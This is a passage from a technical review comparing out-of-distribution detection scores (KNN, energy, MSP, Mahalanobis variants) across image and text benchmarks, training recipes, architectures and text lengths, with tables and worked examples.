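| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 70.3 | 79.6 |

KNN has a worse FPR95 than energy on all eight networks. The 2.6-point gap on ResNet-50 could be due to chance, since the sampling error with 655 images is up to 3.9 points either way. The gap is between 8 and 13 points on six of the other networks. The two methods are closer in AUROC, with KNN better on two networks and tied on one.

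The best of these five scores is still a distance, Relative Mahalanobis++. It scales the features to length 1, measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, and subtracts the distance to the mean of all the data. The subtraction removes whatever makes an image unusual for all classes alike. Even the simple cosine similarity to a class mean has an FPR95 seven points lower than KNN's. On these images, comparing an input with whole classes works better than comparing it with individual training images.

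KNN may have done poorly because the 655 images came through the same collection process as the training set, which presumably contains similar mistakes. If so, some of KNN's stored features come from images of the same kind. The images are OOD in that their true classes are missing from the label set, but statistically they come from the same distribution as the training data, so an estimate of training density is unlikely to flag them.

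Rozumnyi and colleagues also describe an earlier check of popular OOD datasets that affects how to read the ImageNet table at the start of this section. NINCO's creators sampled 400 images from each dataset and removed any that contained an ImageNet object. Only 153 of the 400 photographs of places remained, compared with 288 of textures and 383 of plants. A detector that accepts most of the place photographs as in-distribution is therefore often right. Both KNN and energy had their worst FPR95 on this set, and some of those apparent errors must come from wrong labels.

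Distances can also fail altogether. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict a physical property of a crystal, such as its refractive index. These networks output a number rather than a class, so they have no logits, and the benchmark can't compare distances with MSP or energy. It covers 264 combinations of property, architecture and type of shift, such as training the network without carbides and testing whether the detector recognises them.

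KNN's average AUROC was barely above chance, at 51.2% with k = 20 and 50.8% with k = 50. The best detector, at 53.1%, was the cosine similarity to the nearest training example. This ranks inputs exactly as KNN with k = 1 does, because the distance between vectors of length 1 depends only on the angle between them. The choice of k therefore made little difference.

A better distance formula wouldn't have helped much either. Yu and colleagues, like Li and colleagues before them, trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features, and it averaged only 54.3%. It did no better than chance on three of the five properties. On the other two it averaged 60%, and it separated ID from OOD nearly perfectly in a few cases that the detectors mostly missed.

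These figures are less alarming than they look, because in 111 of the 264 settings the network's predictions were no worse on the OOD materials than on the ID ones, so there was arguably nothing to warn about. In the remaining settings, detection improved as the network's errors grew. The AUROC for the nearest-neighbour cosine was about 18 points higher for each doubling of the OOD error relative to the ID error.

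### What predicts the winner?

The number of classes is the best predictor of whether KNN beats the logit scores, though the evidence is thin. As the number of classes increased in OpenOOD v1.5, KNN went from beating energy on near-OOD detection to trailing it. On ICONIC-444, the advantage of feature methods shrank steadily from the almonds to the 324 foods. Gulati and colleagues' text experiments showed the same trend with far fewer classes. These results fit the earlier argument that a classifier with more classes loses less information between its features and its logits.

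Each of these comparisons varies more than the number of classes. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K are the closest match because they share their OOD datasets, but their networks differ in size and training.

The size of the training set explains less. The seed-and-kernel task has more training images (365,000) than the task with 324 foods (292,000), yet KNN's advantage held up better on the seed-and-kernel task. The number of images per class doesn't fit the results either. KNN's advantage was largest on the almond task, which has about 1,300 images per class, and disappeared on the food task, which has 900. Tajwar and colleagues found that distances did relatively worse when they cut the training data to a tenth, whereas on ICONIC-444 feature methods had their biggest lead on the task with the fewest images. Krumpl and colleagues shrank the almond training set and found that detection got worse,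 but they averaged the result over all detectors, so it doesn't show whether KNN declined more than energy.

Visual variety can't be the whole explanation, because KNN's advantage still shrank even though all four sorting tasks have the same blue background. But it may well explain why KNN does so much better on those tasks than on ImageNet overall.

Whether the OOD data are near or far matters mainly when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, KNN does worse than energy on near-OOD data in OpenOOD v1.5 and in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, whose images are about as near as OOD data can be. With ten classes, KNN does better on both near and far data. Even with many classes, knowing that the data are far isn't enough to predict which score will do better, since KNN is excellent on textures but worse than energy on plants.

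Baran and colleagues tested text classifiers with two to seven classes, where one would expect KNN to do well, so their results are a poor guide to text classifiers with hundreds of classes. The closest evidence is from Gulati and colleagues' classifier of bank questions, where KNN still beat the energy score by two points with three-quarters of the 77 classes.

### Does the ranking survive retraining?

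Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times, except on ImageNet-1K, so their results also show how much each score varies between runs. In the groups listed above, the standard deviation of AUROC is 0.14 to 0.22 points for KNN and 0.05 to 0.92 points for energy. KNN is clearly steadier on the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-200, energy is steadier for near-OOD data, and the two are about equal for far-OOD data. This broadly agrees with the text benchmark, where KNN also varied less between seeds.

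Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between seeds. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between half and six times the estimate. Even so, KNN's three-point lead on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 is too large to attribute to the choice of seed.

Szyc and colleagues got a very different result when they trained ten ResNets on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the seed. Classification accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points. But with photographs of house numbers as OOD data, KNN's best and worst AUROCs were 50 points apart, with a standard deviation of 14.9. Depending on the seed, KNN could be the best or the worst of the seven detectors. The Mahalanobis distance also varied by up to 21.5 points with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, while the logit scores were less sensitive to the seed. Szyc and colleagues suggest that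 the seed changes the features much more than it changes the boundaries between classes.

The two findings are hard to reconcile. House numbers are one of the four far-OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD v1.5. If KNN had varied as much on house numbers in that benchmark, the group average would have had a standard deviation of nearly four points, unless the other datasets happened to offset it. It was 0.14. Szyc and colleagues mostly used a much deeper network, a ResNet-152, and stopped training once the loss had not improved for ten passes, whereas Zhang and colleagues always trained for 100. The stopping point may matter, because Szyc and colleagues also saw the AUROC on house numbers fluctuate from one pass to the next while accuracy stayed flat. Their summary figures also don't show whether one run in ten was very poor or the results were scattered over the whole range.

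In another of their experiments, energy was less stable than KNN. They trained three public versions of the ResNet code for CIFAR-10, which differ in small details of the architecture. On house numbers, energy's AUROC was 89.0%, 79.9% and 70.1%, while KNN's was 92.5%, 93.6% and 88.9%. They trained only one network of each version, so the seed could account for part of the difference between versions.

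On CIFAR-100 with MobileNet, a small network, KNN's rank was steady but low. With every seed, it came between fourth and last of the seven detectors on house numbers, and its AUROC averaged 65.2%.

Changing how the images were split between training and test sets had a similar effect to changing the seed. With CIFAR-100 and house numbers as OOD data, every detector's AUROC varied by more than ten points, and any of four detectors could come first. Drawing a different random sample of OOD images made almost no difference. The variation comes from the trained network, so testing the same network on more images won't reduce it.

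Published rankings often depend on small differences. In the eight comparisons that Szyc and colleagues list from the first OpenOOD, the best detector leads the second by 0.1 to 2.5 points. KNN's near-OOD deficit on ImageNet-1K is larger, at 4.8 points, but it comes from a single network. The results on *Fi-ImageNet-1k* make this deficit more credible, because KNN also had a worse FPR95 than energy on eight separately trained networks.

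## Do the results hold across architectures and training methods?

Two networks trained the same way can differ enough to change which detector performs best. Changing the training method or the architecture can have a larger effect, because training determines only part of what each score measures.

In the two-class example, suppose a second network produces the same features as the first, except that the second coordinate is always zero. The weight vectors ignore that coordinate, so the two networks produce the same logits as each other for any given input, and their accuracy, MSP scores and energy scores are identical. But in the second network, the unusual input (3, 10) has the features (3, 0), and its KNN distance falls from 1.17 to zero. How well KNN distance works depends on the features, and the training loss doesn't force a network to keep features that its predictions don't need.

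Energy has a similar weakness, because cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, uses only the softmax probabilities, which don't change when the same constant is added to every logit. The weak input (0.5, 0) has logits of 0.5 and −0.5, which give an MSP of 0.73 and an energy score of 0.81. A network that gave it logits of 3.5 and 2.5 would have the same MSP and the same loss, but the energy score would be 3.81, above the ordinary point's 3.00. So two networks can produce the same probabilities for every input but give low energy scores to different inputs.

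### Fifty-six versions of one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* isolates the effect of training by comparing 56 networks with the same architecture (ResNet-50) and training data (ImageNet). One follows the original training recipe, 22 use various kinds of data augmentation, which alters the training images, and 15 use adversarial training, which alters them to fool the network. Ten use newer recipes designed for higher accuracy, seven learned their features through contrastive or self-supervised training, and one keeps its spatial filters at random values. The study runs 21 detectors on each network. Its eight OOD datasets range from objects that resemble ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

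In an analysis of variance, the type of OOD data accounts for 34% of the variance in AUROC. The choice of detector accounts for only 7% by itself and the choice of network for 10%, but the interaction between the two accounts for another 21%. Without the near-OOD data, on which every detector performs poorly, the interaction accounts for about a third. Saying that one detector is better than another therefore has limited meaning unless the network is also specified.

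The study also tests the common assumption that more accurate classifiers are better at OOD detection. Among networks with accuracy up to the original recipe's 76.2%, detection tends to improve with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38), although most of these networks are adversarially trained. Above 76.2%, the correlation is −0.08, a very weak decline overall, but some recipes make detection much worse. A network trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, has an accuracy of 77.6% and an AUROC of 89.7%, averaged over all detectors and OOD datasets. The most accurate of the 56 networks, trained with the TorchVision 2 recipe, has an accuracy of 80.9% but an average AUROC of only 74.3%.

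TorchVision 2 combines several techniques that stop a network from becoming too confident, including MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. These techniques also compress the features. The feature vectors become shorter and less spread out, and the largest logits of ID and OOD images overlap more, as the recipe changes from the original through MixUp and CutMix to TorchVision 2. The table gives the FPR95 (in %) of two detectors, with photographs of plants and animals as OOD data. The largest logit is closely related to the energy score, and ReAct caps high activations before computing energy.

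| Training recipe | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

(The study uses OpenOOD's code, so these are presumably shares of ID images flagged, rather than of OOD images accepted.)

ReAct is clearly the better of the two under older training recipes but the worse under newer ones, probably because it relies on a pattern of activations that the newer recipes remove. *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports that KNN, GRAM and a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance held up comparatively well under the newer recipes. This is the best evidence so far that distances are more stable across training methods.

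However, some logit-based scores were stable. GEN, a score based on the entropy of the softmax probabilities, hardly declined among the more accurate networks, and KL-Matching, which also uses only the probabilities, didn't decline at all. SCALE, which rescales activations before computing energy, performed much worse on the more accurate networks but still has the best mean rank over all 56 (5.2 out of 21). GRAM is second with 6.5, and its AUROC averages only 1.7 points lower than with the original recipe.

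The study recommends distances and feature statistics, including KNN, for networks trained with strong regularisation. However, the researchers tuned KNN's k using validation data that included OOD images. MSP and energy have no such setting, so part of KNN's stability may come from the tuning.

### Why accuracy matters more to MSP

MSP varies partly because a classifier is usually less confident about the images it gets wrong, so MSP tends to confuse misclassified ID images with OOD ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* measures this by splitting the ID images into those each network classified correctly and those it misclassified. The figures are AUROCs in %, summarised over the 56 networks.

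| Comparison | MSP | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified ID against OOD | 90.7 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Misclassified ID against OOD | 67.7 | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Correctly classified ID against misclassified ID | 84.8 | 63.2 | 50.0 |

MSP does slightly better than the other two methods on correctly classified images, but it trails KNN by 16 points on misclassified ones.

For a single network, the overall AUROC is the average of the first two rows, weighted by accuracy. At 76% accuracy, this gives 85.2% for MSP and 87.9% for KNN. If accuracy fell to 55%, about the level of the most heavily adversarially trained network, and nothing else changed, MSP would drop to 80.4% and KNN to 86.8%. This helps explain why MSP improves steeply as accuracy rises towards the original recipe's level, while KNN improves only modestly.

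Whether this counts against MSP depends on what the detector is for. If a person will check every flagged input, flagging the classifier's mistakes is useful, and GRAM can't do that.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

A ResNet is a convolutional network, which builds its features from small neighbouring patches of an image. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and computes each patch's features using information from all the others. *CORE* compares 17 detectors on three convolutional networks and two transformers. It reports that logit-based methods are the most consistent group across architectures and that feature-based methods have the largest gap between convolutional networks and transformers. This seems to contradict *One Model, Many Behaviors*.

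Much of the evidence against KNN results from the small number of training images it stores in the main experiments. For the three ImageNet networks, these experiments give every detector about 1% of the training images, or 13 per class. A further experiment uses the full training set. The figures are AUROCs in %, averaged over eight OOD datasets. MDS++ is a Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length 1.

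| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 | 6.2 |
| Energy | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 | 4.7 |
| KNN, 1% of training images | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 | 38.8 |
| KNN, all training images | 79.5 | 77.8 | 85.9 | 8.1 |
| MDS++, all training images | 83.9 | 84.8 | 90.2 | 6.3 |

With the small store, KNN does worse than chance on ViT. With the full store, it comes within two points of energy on ViT and beats it on Swin, the other transformer. Energy still has the smaller spread and the better worst case, but the differences are now modest. MDS++ has a slightly larger spread than energy but a higher AUROC on every network, so a distance-based score can perform well and fairly consistently across architectures.

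A small store doesn't always cause this failure, since Sun and colleagues' 1% sample, with k = 10, worked nearly as well as the full set on a contrastively trained ResNet-50. *CORE* doesn't state its k, and with 13 images per class a large k would reach into other classes. But a large k can't be the whole explanation, because a store ten times larger made KNN worse, at 37.0% on ViT and 71.4% on Swin. *CORE* attributes the problem to hubs, the stored points that are close to too many inputs. Anyone who shrinks the store to save memory should test KNN again on the network they plan to use.

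The claim about feature methods as a group is also weaker than it sounds. In the main results, four of the five feature-based methods have a higher average AUROC on the two transformers than on the three convolutional networks. The fifth, KNN, averages 14 points lower on the transformers. ASH, which removes small activations before recomputing the logits, averages 36 points lower. Two of the convolutional networks were trained on CIFAR-100 rather than ImageNet, and one of those used AugMix, so the comparison changes the training data and method as well as the architecture.

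When KNN uses its full store, the two studies mostly measure different things. *One Model, Many Behaviors* varies the training and keeps the architecture fixed, while *CORE* uses a single network for each combination of architecture and training data. They largely agree where they overlap. *One Model, Many Behaviors* also includes a small test on four vision transformers, in which KNN stays comparatively robust and methods that reshape activations degrade badly. Similarly, *CORE* reports 77.8% for KNN on ViT, against 36.8% for ASH. But these comparisons don't show that KNN is more robust than energy, and the limited evidence across architectures slightly favours energy.

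### Splitting a feature into confidence and residual

*CORE* argues that detectors are inconsistent because a feature vector mixes two signals. One is how strongly the input matches the predicted class, and the other is whether the rest of the vector looks as it normally does for that class. The method separates them. If z is the feature vector and w is the weight vector of the predicted class, then

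z∥ = (z · w / ‖w‖²) w

z⊥ = z − z∥

The first part, z∥, points along the class's weight vector and determines that class's logit. The second part, z⊥, is the residual, which is perpendicular to w. The detector then works as follows:

1. For each class, average the residuals of some training images and keep only the direction of the average.
2. For a new input, compute the energy score as usual.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between the input's residual and the stored direction for its predicted class.
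4. Put both scores on a common scale, using their means and standard deviations on training data, and add them.

Thirteen training images per class are enough to estimate the directions. Using the full training set raises the AUROC by at most 0.8 points.

The method ignores the residual's length, so it can miss an unusual input like (3, 10) in the two-class example. Here z∥ is (3, 0) and the residual is (0, 10). The right-hand training features have an average residual of about (0, 0.07), which points the same way, so the cosine is 1, the most ID-like value possible. ViM detects this input because it uses the residual's length, which is what makes the input unusual. The residual in this example has only one dimension, so it can only point up or down. A ResNet-50 leaves 2,047 dimensions for the residual, which makes an accidental match much less likely.

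*CORE* says that the energy and residual scores fail approximately independently because the classifier discards the residual. This is only partly true. The predicted class's logit does not depend on the residual, but the other logits can, and energy uses all of them. On ID data, the correlation between the two scores ranges from 0.06 to 0.49 across the five networks. Combining them still raises the average AUROC to 84.9%, from 80.6% for energy alone and 81.3% for the residual alone.

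The residual score beats energy on all three ImageNet networks but loses to it on both CIFAR-100 networks. KNN showed roughly the opposite pattern in earlier comparisons, doing relatively worse as the number of classes grew, perhaps because it compares an input with individual images, whereas the residual score compares it with a whole class. Distances to whole classes also beat KNN on the mislabelled ImageNet photographs in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*.

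### Contrastive training and tight clusters

Training can make a network's features better suited to distance scores. Contrastive training suits KNN because it usually compares the directions of feature vectors, as KNN does. When Sun and colleagues switched from standard to contrastive training, KNN's average FPR95 on ImageNet fell from 54.7% to 38.5%. The change of training made over four times as much difference as the choice of score, since KNN beat energy by only 3.7 points on the standard network.

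Contrastive training doesn't necessarily help detectors in general. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the network trained with supervised contrastive learning has an average AUROC of 79.0% over the 21 detectors, the fifth lowest of the 56 networks, even though its accuracy of 77.4% is higher than the original ResNet-50's. KNN could still have benefited, but most of the other detectors can't have benefited much.

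Clustering each class too tightly can also hurt OOD detection. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, an extra loss that pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class. CenterLoss raised accuracy slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%, but lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray suggests that over-tight clusters leave less room to separate OOD inputs and make the covariance matrix harder to use.

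The evidence for this is weak. Each figure comes from one training run. Over five seeds, the version with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If the other version varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about the size of the reported effect. The detector also combined a Mahalanobis distance with two other cues, using a small network trained on examples of OOD images. KNN doesn't use a covariance matrix, so at least half of the explanation wouldn't apply to it.

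However, feature methods did very well on the ICONIC-444 photographs of food, whose classes form much tighter clusters than ImageNet's. Those images vary little to begin with, so the network may not have discarded information to form tight clusters. CenterLoss, by contrast, penalises variation within a class even when that variation would help to detect unfamiliar inputs. The tightness of the clusters therefore probably matters less than the information the network had to discard to produce them.

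The choice of layer matters as well. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, fitted weights to Mahalanobis scores from four stages of a ResNet. Early layers received the most weight for some shifts in one medical dataset, middle layers for another, and late layers for ImageNet. The weights differed even between two near-OOD sets for the same ImageNet network. Their method avoids choosing a layer by scaling each layer's features to length 1, joining them into one vector, and measuring distances in the combined space. KNN normally uses only the last layer before the logits, so it can fail even when an earlier layer contains the relevant information.

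### Text features before and after fine-tuning

Text classifiers usually start from a pretrained language model, so a distance can use features from before or after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two with RoBERTa-base, the same model that Baran and colleagues used. Four of its eight tests involve a background shift. Two of these pair the film reviews of SST-2 and IMDB, once in each direction, and two do the same with tweets and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The other four tests create a semantic shift by holding out some classes of a news or virtual-assistant dataset. The figures are percentages averaged over four tests and five seeds.

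| Score | Background shift, AUROC | Background shift, FPR95 | Semantic shift, AUROC | Semantic shift, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.5 | 88.9 | 77.8 | 56.9 |
| Energy | 64.9 | 89.1 | 78.6 | 54.2 |
| KNN, fine-tuned features | 72.6 | 81.0 | 89.5 | 32.8 |
| KNN, pretrained features | 92.7 | 28.7 | 78.7 | 63.9 |

Fine-tuning lowers KNN's AUROC by 20 points on background shift, where texts come from a new source, and raises it by almost 11 points on semantic shift, where texts contain a new topic or kind of request. Over all eight tests, KNN's AUROC averages 85.7% with pretrained features and 81.0% with fine-tuned ones. MSP and energy can't be computed from the pretrained model alone, because it has no class logits until it is trained on the classes.

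Chen and colleagues think that fine-tuning erases general information about a text that isn't needed to predict its label. To test this, they saved copies of the model while fine-tuning it on SST-2. They then trained small classifiers on each copy's features to predict a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning went on, sentiment accuracy tended to rise, while both classifiers and the detection of IMDB reviews got worse. The loss of information about word order also fits KNN's poor result on the shuffled headlines in the 2023 benchmark.

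Several things change together during fine-tuning, so this is only a correlation, but a second experiment gives better evidence of a cause. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model in ways meant to preserve the pretrained features, then measured the Mahalanobis distance's FPR95. Training the classification layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model worked best. It lowered FPR95 on background shift from 81.0% to 60.3%, but raised it on semantic shift from 33.9% to 41.6%. The untouched pretrained features had an FPR95 of 29.9% on background shift, so even gentle fine-tuning lost much of the useful information.

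These results also weaken the 2023 benchmark's evidence that KNN is more stable than energy. In that benchmark, KNN's mean AUROC was 4.4 points lower on background shift than on semantic shift, while energy's was 14.4 points lower. Here, the gap is 16.9 points for KNN with fine-tuned features and 13.7 for energy. KNN still has the higher AUROC on both types of shift, but its AUROC now differs more between them than energy's does.

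Different datasets may explain part of this. Both studies include SST-2 and IMDB, using each in turn as the in-distribution dataset, and Baran and colleagues report KNN AUROCs of 97.8% and 87.2% on these two tests. With those results, the four background tests could average 72.6% only if KNN averaged about 53% on the toxicity data, barely above chance. Either the toxicity data are very hard or the two studies' fine-tuned models differ a good deal, despite starting from the same pretrained model.

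Both studies used a small model, so the trade-off may not carry over to the hidden states of large language models. A large model prompted to classify without fine-tuning is closest to the pretrained case. Its logits score possible next words rather than the task's classes, so an energy score over them would measure something different.

For models that need fine-tuning, a different training loss can reduce the trade-off. A contrastive loss that keeps classes at least a set distance apart raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC on background shift from 72.3% to 85.5%, and lowered it on semantic shift by only one point. Chen and colleagues also combined distances from the pretrained and fine-tuned models into a single score, GNOME. Its average FPR95 over the eight tests was 8.1 points lower than that of the best earlier method, but it requires running every text through two models.

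## Does text length change the distances?

Baran and colleagues suspected that text length affected some of their results. This is plausible for distances, because a network turns every text, whether ten words or 300, into one vector of the same size before KNN compares it with the training data.

### How a text becomes one vector

A transformer such as RoBERTa splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each. Two common methods turn these into a single vector. Mean pooling averages them, and first-token pooling keeps only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. That vector includes a weighted mixture of the other tokens because of attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different positions. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat both methods as weighted averages in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, though this is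 only an approximation for real transformers.

Averaging more tokens can make unrelated texts look alike. Suppose each token vector is the sum of a part m that all tokens share and a random part that differs from token to token. The random parts partly cancel, so in an average of n tokens their mean squared length falls from σ² to σ²/n. If m has length 1, the cosine between two unrelated texts is roughly

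cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + σ²/n)

With σ² = 1, this gives 0.91 for texts of ten tokens and 0.99 for texts of 150. Both vectors are closer to m for the longer texts, although those texts have no more in common than the shorter ones.

The effect should be weaker in real texts. A film review is about the film throughout, so the part of its vector that reflects the subject doesn't cancel out.

### The same comments at five lengths

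In a November 2026 experiment, Liu and Shu measured the effect of text length directly. They took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the commenters and topics were the same at every length. They then computed the average cosine between pairs of comments.

With DeBERTa, a language model similar to RoBERTa, the average rose steadily from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, using mean pooling and no fine-tuning. The formula above, fitted to the ten-word figure, predicts a higher value of 0.993 at 150 words, so mean pooling preserves some of the differences between the comments.

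They also tried two encoders trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. With BGE, the average cosine rose from 0.452 to 0.612, but with mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no clear trend. On answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, BGE's cosines stayed nearly flat and mpnet's fell as texts grew to about 40 words. So even the direction of the effect is hard to predict for a new model or a new kind of text.

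Naturally short and long comments gave a similar result with DeBERTa. Random pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.879 when both comments had fewer than 15 words, and 0.970 when both had more than 120.

### What this could do to a KNN threshold

For vectors of length 1, a cosine converts to a Euclidean distance as follows:

distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine)

An average cosine of 0.879 corresponds to a root-mean-square distance of 0.49, and 0.970 corresponds to 0.24. Two unrelated long comments are therefore about half as far apart as two unrelated short ones. For the truncated comments the distances are 0.44 and 0.25, so most of the difference remains when the content is the same.

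KNN uses the distance to the k-th closest stored text, not the distance between random pairs. The k-th closest text probably resembles the input in subject, so its distance could shrink with text length by more or less than the average distance between random pairs does. Liu and Shu did not measure how length affects the k-th nearest distance.

If KNN distances were much smaller for long texts than for short ones, a single threshold would work very differently for the two groups. Suppose half the ID texts are short, with distances that average 0.30 and have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the other half are long, with an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.015. If both distributions are normal, the threshold that accepts 95% of all ID texts is 0.338. It flags 10% of the short ID texts and practically none of the long ones. A long OOD text at a distance of 0.25 is more than six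 standard deviations above the average for long ID texts, but the detector accepts it because 0.25 is below the threshold.

A difference in length between the ID and OOD texts also affects the distances. The average cosine between short and long comments can't exceed √(0.879 × 0.970), or 0.923, which puts them at least 0.39 apart. The distance is at this minimum if the average short comment and the average long comment point in the same direction, and the table shows the distances between random pairs in that case.

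| Stored texts | Distance to ID texts of the same length | Distance to OOD texts of the other length |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Long | 0.24 | 0.39 |

When the stored texts are short, long OOD texts are closer to them than the ID texts are, whereas short OOD texts are farther than the ID texts from long stored texts. This fits the text benchmark, where KNN did worse when trained on SST-2, which has short texts, and tested on IMDB, which has long ones, than the other way round.

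This is suggestive, but the distances come from a different model without fine-tuning, and 0.39 is a minimum. If the average directions of short and long texts differed by more than about 18 degrees, long texts would be further from the short stored texts than the short stored texts are from each other. KNN still ranked most pairs correctly in the harder direction, so any effect of length was too weak to reverse most rankings.

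### Length or changes of meaning?

Gao and colleagues, writing in March 2026, think length gets too much of the blame. In their account, embeddings bunch together mainly because long texts move from one subject to another, and pooling averages the subjects. Take k sentence vectors of length 1, and let D be the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between them. The average cosine distance between the sentences and their pooled vector is then

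1 − √(1 − D(k − 1)/k)

If ten sentences are identical, D is 0 and the pooled vector matches each of them exactly. If D is 0.4, the average distance from the sentences to the pooled vector is 0.2. The pooled vector is therefore farther from the sentences on average when they vary more.

To separate length from changes of meaning, Gao and colleagues lengthened sentences from scientific abstracts and from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in three ways:

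- They repeated each sentence two, five or ten times, which adds length but no new meaning.
- They joined each sentence to the ones that followed it in the text.
- They joined each sentence to others drawn at random from the same collection.

On the scientific abstracts, repeating a sentence reduced the average distance between BGE embeddings slowly. Joining consecutive sentences reduced it faster, and joining ten random sentences reduced it about three times as much as repeating one sentence ten times. The pattern was similar for *Alice*. Ten random sentences are about as long as one sentence repeated ten times, so length can't explain the difference.

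They also tested nearest-neighbour search, which is closer to what KNN uses. They searched the lengthened texts for the best match to each of 1,000 original sentences. The search almost always found the same match as before when they had lengthened the texts by repetition, but at most about 70% of the time when they had joined different sentences.

That second figure probably overstates the damage, because each original sentence appears in about ten different texts in the ten-sentence versions, so a search can return a text that contains the sentence and still count as wrong. The good result for repetition is also limited evidence that KNN is stable, because a detector compares the distance with a threshold, and the distance can change even if the nearest neighbour stays the same.

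Repetition alone can have a large effect in other models. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned MiniLM, a small language model, on pairs of short questions, 98.5% of which had fewer than 30 tokens. Repeating "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" 100 times each raised the cosine similarity between them from 0.06 to 0.42, which shortens the distance from 1.37 to 1.08. For two questions with similar meanings, the cosine similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.63.

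They trace this to attention. Repetition copies every token except the marker at the start, so the marker receives a smaller share of the attention. The tokens that already dominated the text gain the most, and the remaining tokens become more like them. In MiniLM without the fine-tuning, repetition tended to lower the cosines instead.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that this kind of training spreads embeddings evenly only over the range of text lengths it included. They used 100 repetitions instead of Gao and colleagues' ten, and their model was trained on hardly any long texts, which may explain why repetition mattered so much more. Testing a classifier on full IMDB reviews after training it on SST-2's short phrases creates a similar mismatch in length, although that classifier is trained on sentiment labels and not on pairs of questions.

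*Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2024) offers a third explanation, that attention smooths out the differences between tokens more strongly as a text gets longer. The paper reports that the accuracy of a sentiment classifier using BGE embeddings of IMDB reviews fell from 75.6% to 59.0% as the reviews got longer.

These explanations are compatible, and Gao and colleagues' evidence doesn't rule out a direct effect of length. Their measure of "semantic shift" multiplies the average distance between sentences by the sum of the distances between neighbouring ones. A longer text adds more terms to the sum, so its shift can be larger even if its meaning changes no faster. If every distance is 0.4, a text of two sentences has a shift of 0.16 and a text of ten has a shift of 1.44. Their comparison of repeated and random sentences is better evidence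 because it holds length roughly constant.

The right correction depends on the cause. If distances shrink mainly because the meaning changes within a text, a 300-word review that sticks to one complaint should stay farther from other texts than one of the same length that moves between topics. Adjusting for word count would treat the two reviews alike.

Pooling can also hide an unusual sentence inside an otherwise normal text. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) changed the meaning of one sentence in an English text and tested whether embedding models matched a translation to the original text rather than the altered one. Accuracy was on average 15.4% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences.

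### Do MSP and energy also drift with length?

*Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kelly and Smyth, 2022) provides some direct evidence on how text length relates to MSP. Kelly and Smyth fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The model was right 98% of the time. Errors were least common in reviews of about 300 to 700 characters and more common in very short and very long ones.

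Before any correction, the model was overconfident at every length. A standard calibration, which adjusts confidence without using the length of the review, reduced the average gap between predicted and actual error at different lengths from 1.93 to 0.37 percentage points. Because this calibration assigns equal scores the same confidence, the predicted error can follow the actual error across lengths only if MSP varies with length. The model remained overconfident on very short reviews, so MSP did not fall far enough on them.

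This drift is partly desirable, since a classifier should assign lower confidence to texts it is more likely to misclassify. But it would cause false alarms in an OOD detector, because an ID review could score low just because it is short.

Adding words without adding information seems to affect MSP very little. In one test in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the OOD examples have "and true is true" appended five times to the first sentence. MSP's AUROC was 51.6%, so the 20 extra words hardly changed how the examples ranked.

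Neither study tested the energy score, and published tests of how it varies with text length are hard to find, but the two-class example gives a reason to expect some drift. Suppose a review's vector is the average of ten sentence vectors. If all ten lie at (3, 0), MSP is 0.998 and the energy score is 3.00. If three of them lie at (−3, 0) because the reviewer also had complaints, the average is (1.2, 0), so MSP drops to 0.92 and energy to 1.29. The KNN distance stays at 0.034 because the direction hasn't changed. Longer reviews have more room for mixed opinions, so in this example the logit scores would drift with length while the KNN distance would not.

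Longer texts also give a classifier more evidence, which could push the logits the other way. Without measurements, we can't say whether text length changes the energy score less than it changes the KNN distance.

### A score that length ruined

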